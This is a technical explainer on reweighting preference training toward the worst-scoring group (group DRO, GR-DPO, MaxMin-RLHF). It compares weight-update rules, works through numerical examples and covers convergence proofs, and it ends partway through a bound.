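# Reweighting preference training toward the worst-scoring group: convergence, oscillation and overcorrection

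## Preference training with several groups, and the aim of helping the worst-off

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. They usually pool everyone's choices and fit the model to the pool. But people want different things, so a model that fits the pool well on average can fit some contributors badly. One remedy is to sort the training data into groups, measure during training how well the model fits each group, and give more weight to whichever currently fares worst. This general technique is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It is awkward to run because the weights and the model's results keep changing each other.

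### Training on pairwise comparisons

Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r$, and makes the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

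Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of about 1.4 means that four people in five choose the better answer.

In the classical procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the recorded comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training began:

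$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far that distribution departs from the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to the text it was fitted on, and without a penalty the language model tends to settle on a single high-reward answer.

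Their paper also showed how to do without the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another, so the comparisons can train the language model directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

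$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss is small when training has raised the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the loser's. A close relative, identity preference optimization (IPO), drops the logarithmic loss and penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, which discourages the model from pushing the margin up without limit.

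### Eighty against twenty

Suppose we have 100 comparisons between two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Eighty come from a group that always prefers A, and twenty from a group that always prefers B. The prompt does not indicate which group is asking. If the model assigns probability $p$ to "A beats B" under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average loss is $-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.8$.

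Training stops there because the two groups' gradients cancel. Under the DPO loss, each comparison contributes a gradient proportional to the probability that the model gives to the order opposite its label. At $p = 0.8$, that probability is 0.2 for a majority comparison and 0.8 for a minority comparison. The 80 majority comparisons and 20 minority comparisons therefore balance, since $80 \times 0.2 = 20 \times 0.8$. The loss per comparison is then 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority.

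A probability of 0.8 matches an 80/20 split, but the trained model's answers are far more lopsided. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, one of the values tried by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The trained model then favours A by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. It would write the two answers in the proportion 4 to 1 only at $\beta = 1$. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost vanish from the output. They note that with no penalty, a 51 to 49 split is enough to cause it.

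Real training runs show the same drift. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews, with 80% of the preferences favouring positive sentiment and 20% favouring brevity. The resulting model wrote very positive reviews and ignored the preference for short ones. In a second test, they fitted a single reward model to two groups of simulated users and varied the ratio between them. At 1:1, the reward model predicted the choices of the group that later became the minority with an accuracy of 0.704. This fell to 0.488 at 2:1, slightly worse than chance, and to 0.42 at 10:1, so most of the loss came with a modest imbalance. The majority's accuracy rose only from 0.668 to 0.716.

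Training on pooled comparisons strictly follows the majority only when there are two answers to choose from. With more, it ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this result through several rediscoveries and note that it favours answers nobody minds much. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. Short and long summaries each give a higher average reward than medium ones, yet DPO ranks medium first, so a group can lose out to a compromise as well as to a larger group.

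### Group weights and worst-group loss

A group here is a labelled part of the training data, such as the answers from one country's annotators or the prompts for one task. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan as five groups. The average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$ is $L_g(\theta)$, and the group weight $w_g$ is the group's share of the training objective. Weights are non-negative and sum to one. Ordinary pooled training sets each weight to the group's share of the data.

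Worst-group loss is the largest of the $L_g(\theta)$. Group DRO looks for the model that makes it as small as possible, and the same aim can take the form of a contest between the model and the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\, L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\,\max_{w}\,\sum_{g} w_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. For a fixed model, the group losses are constants, and moving weight from a group with a lower loss to one with a higher loss raises the sum. The maximum therefore comes when the worst group has all the weight. If two groups tie for worst, any split of the weight between them gives the same maximum. In the example above, at $p = 0.8$, the weighted sum is $0.22(1-w) + 1.61w$, where $w$ is the minority's weight, and it increases until $w = 1$.

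The model, though, changes during training. For the same example, the table shows where training ends if the minority's weight is fixed at a given value.

| Minority's weight | Probability of "A beats B" | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

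The best model for the worst-off group comes from weighting the groups equally. But for any other model, the weights that maximize the loss put everything on a single group. This mismatch causes much of the trouble with these methods. The table also shows that helping the worst-off group triples the majority's loss and raises the average loss over all hundred comparisons from 0.50 to 0.69. Ramesh and colleagues (2024), who apply the objective to the DPO and IPO losses under the names GR-DPO and GR-IPO, concede that it may be overly conservative and offer a parameter for trading worst-group against average performance. They also reduce the conflict by adding the group's name to each prompt, which lets one model learn different answers for different groups. The groups then compete for the model's capacity and training time instead of for one shared answer.

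Shirali and colleagues object to max-min aims because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every reward in one group leaves its members' choices unchanged, but that group may no longer have the lowest reward. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (up to a constant) ranks the answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. This is an argument against methods that compare reward levels between groups, such as MaxMin-RLHF. It applies less to GR-DPO, which compares losses, because adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its loss. Comparing losses has its own problem, though, because a group whose members contradict one another has a high loss under any model.

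### Size weights, performance weights and separate models

Adaptive group weights are easy to confuse with fixed reweighting by size, which counts the members of each group before training and gives examples from small groups more weight, so that every group has the same total weight. This would be enough in the example of eighty against twenty, where equal weights are the right ones. It doesn't help when groups are the same size but some are harder to fit. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested that case on synthetic data. The size correction was the same as ordinary training, while adaptive weights still lowered the worst-group loss.

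Adaptive reweighting responds to a group's current performance rather than its size, so a large group can gain weight and a small one can lose it. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Who Should We Listen to More?* when deciding whose preferences to collect from real people and whose to leave to an AI simulator. They give priority to people whom the data currently represent badly, and this priority fades as the data improve. Separately, a developer may assign a fixed importance to certain users because of the product's purpose, as when a tutoring program favours students who like guided questions. Those users may already be well represented, so the two priorities can favour different people.

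Training a separate model for each group means that improving the model for one group doesn't make it worse for another. Shirali and colleagues warn that individual reward models require additional training and storage, and a single shared model is unavoidable when the system cannot tell which type of user it is serving. They add that a shared model may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than taste. Other designs combine separate and shared models. *Prompts to Proxies*, a 2025 paper, describes methods that fine-tune a model for each community and then merge the results, and MaxMin-RLHF learns one reward model per group but trains one language model against all of them.

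### From image classifiers to reasoning tasks

The idea came to preference training from other areas of machine learning. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) applied it to the topics in a text corpus, giving more weight to topics with high loss. In the same year, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave group DRO its standard form for classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They tested it on data including 4,795 bird photographs, only 56 of which showed waterbirds against a land background. A conventionally trained classifier scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Group DRO combined with a strong penalty on large parameters raised the worst-group score to 84.6%. In 2024, MaxMin-RLHF and then GR-DPO applied the aim to preferences. The MaxMin-RLHF paper also proved a limit on how well a single reward can serve a distinctive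 minority. By early 2026, the groups were often problems or tasks rather than people. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics problems by how often the model currently solved them, so problems changed groups during training. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, treated each reasoning task as a group and reported worst-task accuracy 16 to 28 percentage points above the standard method. Work on preferences also continues. *TPO* (2026) extends robust DPO to cover uncertainty about the labels and prompts as well as the group weights.

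The initials GRPO have two meanings in these papers. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used them for Group Robust Preference Optimization, their name for the whole approach behind GR-DPO and GR-IPO. Far more often they stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others. Ramesh used the initials in this second sense in 2026. A survey, *RLHF* (2025), adopted the name GR-DPO to avoid the clash, but *FinRegQA-EU* (September 2026), a paper on financial regulation, still used GRPO for Group Robust Preference Optimization. Panaganti and colleagues warn that the word "group" is also ambiguous, since in GRPO it refers to the several answers sampled for one prompt. Here GRPO always means the reinforcement learning method, and "group" always means a part of the training data.

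### The feedback loop and its faults

In practice, the training program tackles the min-max problem iteratively. It measures the groups' losses on a small batch of data, raises the weights of the groups with higher losses, and updates the model under the new weights, repeating these steps thousands of times. When this works, the weights settle near values at which no group can improve without making an equally badly off group worse.

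Reweighting toward the worst-scoring group can fail in several ways. The weights may oscillate, because extra weight improves the worst group while another falls behind, and the weight then shifts to that group and later back again. They may also collapse, leaving nearly all the weight on one group for long stretches while the others receive almost no training. Ramesh and colleagues (2026) saw both in a single run. The weight of the worst task rose sharply toward one and stayed there until a different task became the worst, and a number puzzle called Countdown received almost no weight after the early steps. Reweighting overcorrects when a group keeps its extra weight after it is no longer the worst, which leaves less weight for the other groups.

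Because the measurements are noisy, a few unlucky examples can make a group look worse than it is, and the program then reweights in response to that noise. *STaR-DRO* (2026) identifies preference data as especially vulnerable to this, because such datasets tend to contain few observations per group. Some groups also never catch up. If a group's labels are partly random or its members disagree, no model can reduce its loss below a certain level, and the program may keep adding weight to that group long after the model has learned everything it can from the group's data.

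## How group losses are turned into weights

At every training step, the program computes a loss for each group, which measures how badly the model fits that group, and turns these losses into group weights. Published methods mostly use one of three rules. The simplest puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Multiplicative weights enlarges each group's existing weight by a factor that depends on its loss. The softmax rule ignores the existing weights and computes new ones from the latest losses. To compare them, suppose three groups have losses of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 and start with equal weights.

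### Training on the worst group alone

MaxMin-RLHF uses the simplest rule. It first has to find the groups, because its data record who made each choice but not that person's group. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each person to the model that best predicts their choices. They then refit each model on the people assigned to it and repeat. In tests on simulated users of two types, four rounds were enough to sort everyone correctly.

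Each iteration of the main loop then computes the average reward that the current language model earns from each group's reward model and picks the group with the lowest average. It updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other groups don't affect that update, so applying this rule to the losses in the example gives weights of 1, 0 and 0 from the first step.

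The weights don't depend on how far behind the worst group is. If two groups have losses of 0.601 and 0.600, the first gets all the weight, and a tiny change in either loss can reverse the weights. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* also selected the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found its algorithm unstable in some settings. They instead changed the weights gradually, which they considered important for both stability and proving convergence.

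### Multiplicative weights

Their update multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times the weight step size $\eta$, then rescales so that the weights sum to one:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{j} w_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

With a step size of 1, the three weights in the example grow by factors of 2.01, 1.82 and 1.65. After rescaling they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so a single step makes little difference. But the next step starts from these weights rather than from equal ones, so the gaps compound.

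At each step, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues picks one group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draws an example from it instead of measuring every group's loss. It multiplies that group's weight by the exponential factor, rescales all the weights, and takes a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight. In practice, it uses small batches instead of single examples. The procedure changes the running time by less than 5% compared with ordinary training, because ordinary training already computes the losses and gradients.

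### GR-DPO step by step

GR-DPO applies the same idea to preference comparisons but samples them differently. Let $N$ be the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from group $g$. The algorithm in Ramesh and colleagues (2024) repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group with probability $N_g/N$, then draw a comparison from it. This is the same as drawing from the pooled data at random.
2. Compute the DPO loss on that comparison, $\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the winner's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the loser's.
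3. Update the group's weight: $w_g \leftarrow w_g \exp\!\big(\eta\,\tfrac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\big)$.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum.
5. Update the model, using the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\,\tfrac{N}{N_g}\,w_g\,\nabla_\theta \ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the model's own step size. If this takes the parameters outside the permitted region, move them back to its nearest point.

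The paper's description of the algorithm omits the minus sign in step 2, although a formula in its appendix includes it. Without the minus sign, an implementation would reduce the weight of badly fitted groups and train the model to prefer the losing answers.

The factor $N/N_g$ cancels the effect of group size. With eighty comparisons from one group and twenty from another, the factor is 1.25 for the majority and 5 for the minority. Minority comparisons are drawn a quarter as often but count four times as much, so each step adds, on average, $\eta L_g$ to the logarithm of a group's weight before rescaling, whatever the group's size. Sagawa and colleagues pick each group with equal probability, which makes the correction unnecessary. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) analysed both schemes and chose size-proportional sampling as the more numerically stable.

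As in ordinary DPO, a comparison that the model already orders correctly and confidently has little effect on it, even when the comparison's group has a large weight.

The step size must be chosen carefully because its effect depends on the scale of the loss. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used 0.5 for GR-DPO in synthetic tests, some of which had groups in the proportion 80 to 20. In the earlier example, ordinary training stops with a loss of 1.61 for the minority and 0.22 for the majority. With a step size of 0.5, one minority comparison at that point would multiply the minority's weight by $e^{0.5 \times 5 \times 1.61}$, or about 56, while one majority comparison would multiply the majority's weight by only 1.15. If the two weights started equal, the minority comparison would raise the minority's share from 0.5 to 0.98.

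For GR-IPO on the five-country survey data, they used a step size of 0.0000005, partly because the IPO loss can be very large. With $\beta$ = 0.01, the target margin is 50, and a model identical to the reference has a loss of $50^2$, or 2,500. Under the update above, one comparison at the start of training would raise its group's weight by about 0.4% for Japan, the largest group, and 1% for China, the smallest. They also halved the step size whenever they cut the model's learning rate.

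For small linear models, the paper gives a simpler version of GR-IPO. It computes each group's loss on all of that group's data, updates all the group weights together, and solves a weighted regression for the model parameters. With the IPO loss, this regression has an exact solution, so each update gives the best fit for the current weights, whereas an update to a large language model would move it only slightly toward that fit.

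### Recomputing the weights with a softmax

A softmax turns a list of numbers into weights by exponentiating each one and rescaling:

$$w_g = \frac{e^{sL_g}}{\sum_j e^{sL_j}}.$$

The sharpness $s$, whose inverse is the temperature, sets how strongly the weights favour high losses. At $s=0$ all groups have equal weight, and as $s$ grows the rule approaches training on the worst group alone.

*APPA* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for federated preference training, in which the groups' data stay with separate participants. It weights the groups by a softmax over their past rewards, with a temperature of 0.1 and the sign reversed so that the lowest reward gets the largest weight. A group whose past reward is 0.1 lower than another's therefore gets 2.7 times the weight. Every group keeps some influence on every update, which the paper contrasts with MaxMin-RLHF.

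Panaganti and colleagues use a softmax of smoothed losses in Prompt-GDRO, their method for reweighting mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. For each group they keep a running average,

$$S_g \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,S_g + \rho\,L_g,$$

and exponentiate it, with limits on extreme values. They describe the method as a form of multiplicative weights, but it behaves differently from GR-DPO, because a running average gradually forgets old losses and a running sum keeps them all. They also use the average loss per problem rather than the total, so that a group doesn't gain weight simply because its problems come up often.

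Prompt-GDRO multiplies each problem's contribution by the exponentiated score, without dividing by the sum over groups. The ratios between groups are the same (up to a cap), but the model's updates become larger when all the scores rise together. Panaganti and colleagues treat this as a change in the overall step size.

### Accumulated loss and present loss

If the three losses in the example stay fixed, the rules give these weights:

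| Rule | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group only | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, step size 1 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |

Multiplicative weights and the softmax agree after one step and then diverge. Chaining the multiplicative updates together shows why. Starting from equal weights, after $t$ steps,

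$$w_g \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_g^{(i)}\Big),$$

where $L_g^{(i)}$ is the group's loss at step $i$. This is a softmax of accumulated loss. While the losses stay fixed, it is the same as a softmax of present loss whose sharpness increases at every step.

The softmax rule works like what control engineers call proportional control, which responds to the present error, and multiplicative weights works like integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. A heater under proportional control runs harder the colder the room is now, while under integral control its output depends on how cold the room has been and for how long.

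Suppose that after twenty steps the first group improves to 0.50 and the third worsens to 0.70. The softmax rule immediately swaps their weights. Under multiplicative weights, the first group still has 0.87 of the weight and the third has 0.02. Ten steps after the change, the three weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and they become equal only after twenty steps. Until then, the group with the lowest loss has more weight than the group with the highest. If the original gap had lasted a thousand steps, the correction would also have taken a thousand. A running average with $\rho = 0.1$ would put the third group ahead after about seven steps, however long the earlier gap had lasted.

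Integral control also has an advantage, because a proportional rule responds only while there is an error. If the best model for the worst-off group requires two groups to have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the softmax rule can hold those weights only while the first group's loss is higher by $\ln 4/s$, which is 1.39 at temperature 1 and 0.14 at temperature 0.1. The multiplicative-weights rule, which is integral, can hold any weights when the losses are equal. Its weights keep moving until either the losses are equal or the groups with lower losses have almost no weight left.

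Work on constrained optimization has dealt with a very similar problem. Minimizing worst-group loss is equivalent to minimizing a number $m$ subject to $L_g \le m$ for every group, and the group weights are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. The usual way to learn a multiplier is to keep adding the current violation to it, which is integral control. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) adds a proportional term to prevent overshoot. This term raises the multiplier faster when the violation is large, and can begin to lower it before the violation has disappeared. The equivalent for group weights would be to start withdrawing weight from the worst group while it is still catching up.

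*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) also modifies the integral term. The sum of violations grows quickly when the constraint is tight and the initial behaviour is unsafe, so the paper replaces the sum with a running average of the same form as Prompt-GDRO's. These results don't carry over exactly to multiplicative weights, because that method adds to the logarithm of a weight rather than to the weight itself, and its weights have to sum to one.

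### The objective behind the softmax

Training with softmax weights is also ordinary gradient descent on a single objective, a smooth substitute for worst-group loss. Panaganti and colleagues derive it by adding a reward for evenness to the problem of choosing the weights. For $K$ groups,

$$F_s(\theta) = \max_{w}\left\{\sum_{g} w_g L_g(\theta) + \frac{1}{s}H(w)\right\}, \qquad H(w) = -\sum_{g} w_g\log w_g.$$

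$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one group to another must make no difference, so $L_g - \frac{1}{s}(\log w_g + 1)$ must be the same for all groups. This gives $w_g \propto e^{sL_g}$, the softmax rule. Substituting these weights back into the formula gives

$$F_s(\theta) = \frac{1}{s}\log\sum_{g} e^{sL_g(\theta)}, \qquad \nabla F_s(\theta) = \sum_g w_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

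The first formula is called log-sum-exp. It follows from the second formula that a gradient step on the log-sum-exp is the same as a gradient step on the weighted losses, if the program recomputes the weights from the current losses at each step. If the losses are smoothed or noisy, the two steps match only approximately.

The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term, and at most $K$ times that term. It follows that

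$$\max_g L_g \;\le\; F_s \;\le\; \max_g L_g + \frac{\log K}{s}.$$

The same bound applies to the trained model. If $\theta_s$ minimizes the log-sum-exp and $\theta^*$ minimizes worst-group loss, then

$$\max_g L_g(\theta_s) \le F_s(\theta_s) \le F_s(\theta^*) \le \max_g L_g(\theta^*) + \frac{\log K}{s}.$$

Using a softmax can therefore raise the worst group's loss by at most $(\log K)/s$. For three groups, this bound is 1.10 at temperature 1, which is larger than any loss in the example and so guarantees very little. It falls to 0.11 at temperature 0.1 and 0.011 at temperature 0.01.

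Two earlier papers use almost the same formula, but with an average inside the logarithm instead of a sum. This subtracts a constant, $(\log K)/s$, and doesn't change which model is best. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) applies the formula to individual examples and shows that it goes from the average loss at zero sharpness to the maximum loss as the sharpness grows without limit. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) discusses the version for groups. For the losses in the example, which average 0.60, the formula gives 0.63 at temperature 0.1 and 0.603 at temperature 1, so at temperature 1 the softmax rule gives the groups nearly equal weight.

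Multiplicative weights solves a similar problem at each step, maximizing the weighted loss minus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights, $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, w_{\text{old}})$. The entropy term in the softmax rule amounts to the same penalty measured from equal weights, so only the softmax rule pulls the weights back toward equality at every step.

### Loss, reward or accuracy

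The group weights can be computed from a different measure than the loss that trains the model. Developers usually care about something closer to accuracy, such as the share of comparisons that the model orders correctly. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training the model. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) therefore replaces it with a continuous loss. Computing the weights doesn't require a gradient, so they could still be based on accuracy.

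Which group counts as worst can depend on whether groups are compared by loss or by accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct order a probability of 0.6 for every comparison in one group. Its accuracy on that group is 100% and its average loss is 0.51. In a second group, it gives the correct order a probability of 0.95 for nine comparisons in ten and 0.3 for the tenth. Its accuracy there is 90% and its average loss is 0.17. The second group is therefore worse by accuracy but better by loss.

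Ramesh and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict in some of their synthetic tests, where two groups were the same size but one was harder to learn. GR-IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO, but its top-ranked answers had lower true rewards for the worst-off group. They attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO did not have this problem and had the highest worst-group rewards of all the methods tested.

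Overfitting also makes training loss a poor guide to performance on small groups. A large model can memorize a few dozen examples, with almost no loss on them, and still do badly on new examples from the same group. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $N_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, and would add 0.04 for a group of 3,000. On the bird data, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

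MaxMin-RLHF and *APPA* use reward, which is closer to what the training is meant to improve. But Shirali and colleagues object that rewards learned from comparisons may not be on the same scale across groups. Reasoning tasks mostly avoid this problem because a program can check the answers, and a reward for a correct answer means much the same in every task.

Reinforcement learning adds another complication, because the quantity that trains the model may not reflect how well it performs. GRPO scores each sampled answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. If the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero. Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out that a task the model fails completely can therefore look the same as one it has mastered.

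Even when a prompt gets a mix of right and wrong answers, the advantages add up to zero. With one right answer in four, they are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Before the model has changed, the GRPO objective gives each answer's advantage the same weight, so apart from the KL penalty it is zero for every prompt. Training on it still makes the right answers more likely, but its value at that point doesn't depend on how many were right. Prompt-GDRO nevertheless uses this objective, with its sign reversed and a KL penalty added, as the loss that sets its weights. It groups prompts by how often the model solves them, but the weights depend only on the loss.

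Multi-Task GRPO (Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights using each task's actual reward, but still trains the model on the GRPO objective. Its weight update accumulates past results, as multiplicative weights does, but multiplies each change by the task's current weight. A task whose weight has fallen to 0.01 therefore responds a hundred times more slowly than under multiplicative weights, and can take a long time to recover.

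The method also considers improvement, giving more weight to tasks with a low value of $I_k + \lambda J_k$, where $J_k$ is the task's reward, $I_k$ is the latest change in its GRPO objective, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term is enough alone. Improvement, for example, doesn't distinguish a mastered task from a hopeless one, since both show none. The changes in a quantity add up to its present value minus its starting value, so if $I_k$ measured changes in reward, accumulating it would add what control theory calls a proportional term to an otherwise integral rule. The match is only loose, because the GRPO objective is redefined for each batch.

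### Applying the weights

The program can apply the weights in two ways. GR-DPO and Prompt-GDRO multiply each example's contribution to the update by its group's weight. Multi-Task GRPO draws more prompts from the tasks with higher weights. Under GRPO, sampling this way can fail without a correction, because prompts whose answers all earn the same reward contribute nothing to training. In the experiments of Ramesh and colleagues (2026), such prompts were much more common in ARC, a set of pattern puzzles, than in the Zebra logic puzzles, so ARC had less influence on the model than its weight should have given it.

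The method discards uninformative prompts and draws replacements until each task has its intended share of useful ones. To save time, it estimates how many prompts it will discard and draws extra from the start, up to a fixed limit. For example, if 60% of a task's prompts are usually uninformative, it draws 2.5 times as many.

A developer can also limit the adaptive weights $w_g$ by mixing them with fixed weights $\mu_g$. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) do this with a trade-off parameter $\chi$, which makes each group's share of the objective $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi w_g$. With equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, the weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 from the example become 0.60, 0.23 and 0.17. No group's share can then fall below a sixth, however long its loss stays lower than the others'.

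## What the convergence proofs promise

Convergence proofs for group DRO mostly rely on regret, a measure from online learning theory. Regret is the difference between the total loss over a training run and the total that the best fixed choice in hindsight would have given. It is measured separately for the model and for the group weights. If both regrets are small when averaged over the training steps, the average of all the models visited in training has a worst-group loss close to the lowest possible. The proofs establish much less about the final model, which developers normally deploy.

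### From low regret to a good average model

Write $\phi(\theta,w)=\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$ for the weighted loss, and suppose that a run of $T$ steps visits models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_T$. The two regrets are

$$R_\theta=\sum_t \phi(\theta_t,w_t)-\min_\theta\sum_t\phi(\theta,w_t),\qquad R_w=\max_w\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,w)-\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,w_t).$$

$R_\theta$ is the loss that a single well-chosen model would have saved against the same sequence of weights. $R_w$ is the extra loss that a single well-chosen set of weights would have exposed in the same sequence of models. With $\bar\theta$ and $\bar w$ for the averages over the run,

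$$\begin{aligned}\max_w \phi(\bar\theta,w)&\le \max_w \tfrac1T\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,w)\\&=\tfrac1T\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,w_t)+\tfrac{R_w}{T}\\&=\min_\theta\phi(\theta,\bar w)+\tfrac{R_\theta+R_w}{T}\\&\le\min_\theta\max_w\phi(\theta,w)+\tfrac{R_\theta+R_w}{T}.\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds when the losses are convex, because the average model's loss is then at most the average of the models' losses. The two equalities follow from the definitions of regret, and the last inequality holds because a model's loss under its worst weights is at least its loss under $\bar w$. The left side is the worst-group loss of the average model, so that loss exceeds the optimum by at most the sum of the two average regrets.

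The last step is to show that the regrets grow more slowly than $T$. For $K$ groups with exactly measured losses between 0 and $B$, multiplicative weights has a regret of at most $\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta B^2T}{8}$. The first term is large when the step size $\eta$ is small, because weight shifts slowly to the worst group, and the second is large when $\eta$ is large, because the weights change too much at each step. The bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}/B$, where the average regret is at most $B\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$. With five groups, losses of at most 1 and 10,000 steps, the step size is 0.036 and the average regret is at most 0.009. The model's average regret under gradient descent also falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

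The best step size depends on the number of training steps $T$, so a developer has to fix $T$ in advance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, also analyse step sizes that shrink during training. These let the developer stop at any step $t$, and the bound is worse only by a factor of about $\log t$.

Besides convexity, the proofs assume an upper limit on the losses and on the size of their gradients, since a single very large loss could undo many good steps. The parameters must stay in a bounded convex region, which limits how far the best model in hindsight can be from the starting point. The measurements must also be unbiased, meaning their average over random draws equals the true loss or gradient of the current model.

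This last property is easy to lose by accident. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier method, by Haghtalab and colleagues, saved data by reusing the same examples for several steps. After the first few steps, the model had already changed in response to those examples, so their losses were no longer a fair sample. Zhang and colleagues also found a gap in a proof by Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*. The proof compared the run against weights fixed in advance, but the worst weights for the average model depend on the whole run.

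### The bound for GR-DPO

Ramesh and colleagues (2024) prove that the average iterate of GR-DPO has an expected error of order $1/\sqrt T$ under these premises. Their appendix gives the constant:

$$\mathbb E[\text{error}]\;\le\;2\sqrt{10\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+K B_\ell^2\ln K}{T}}.$$

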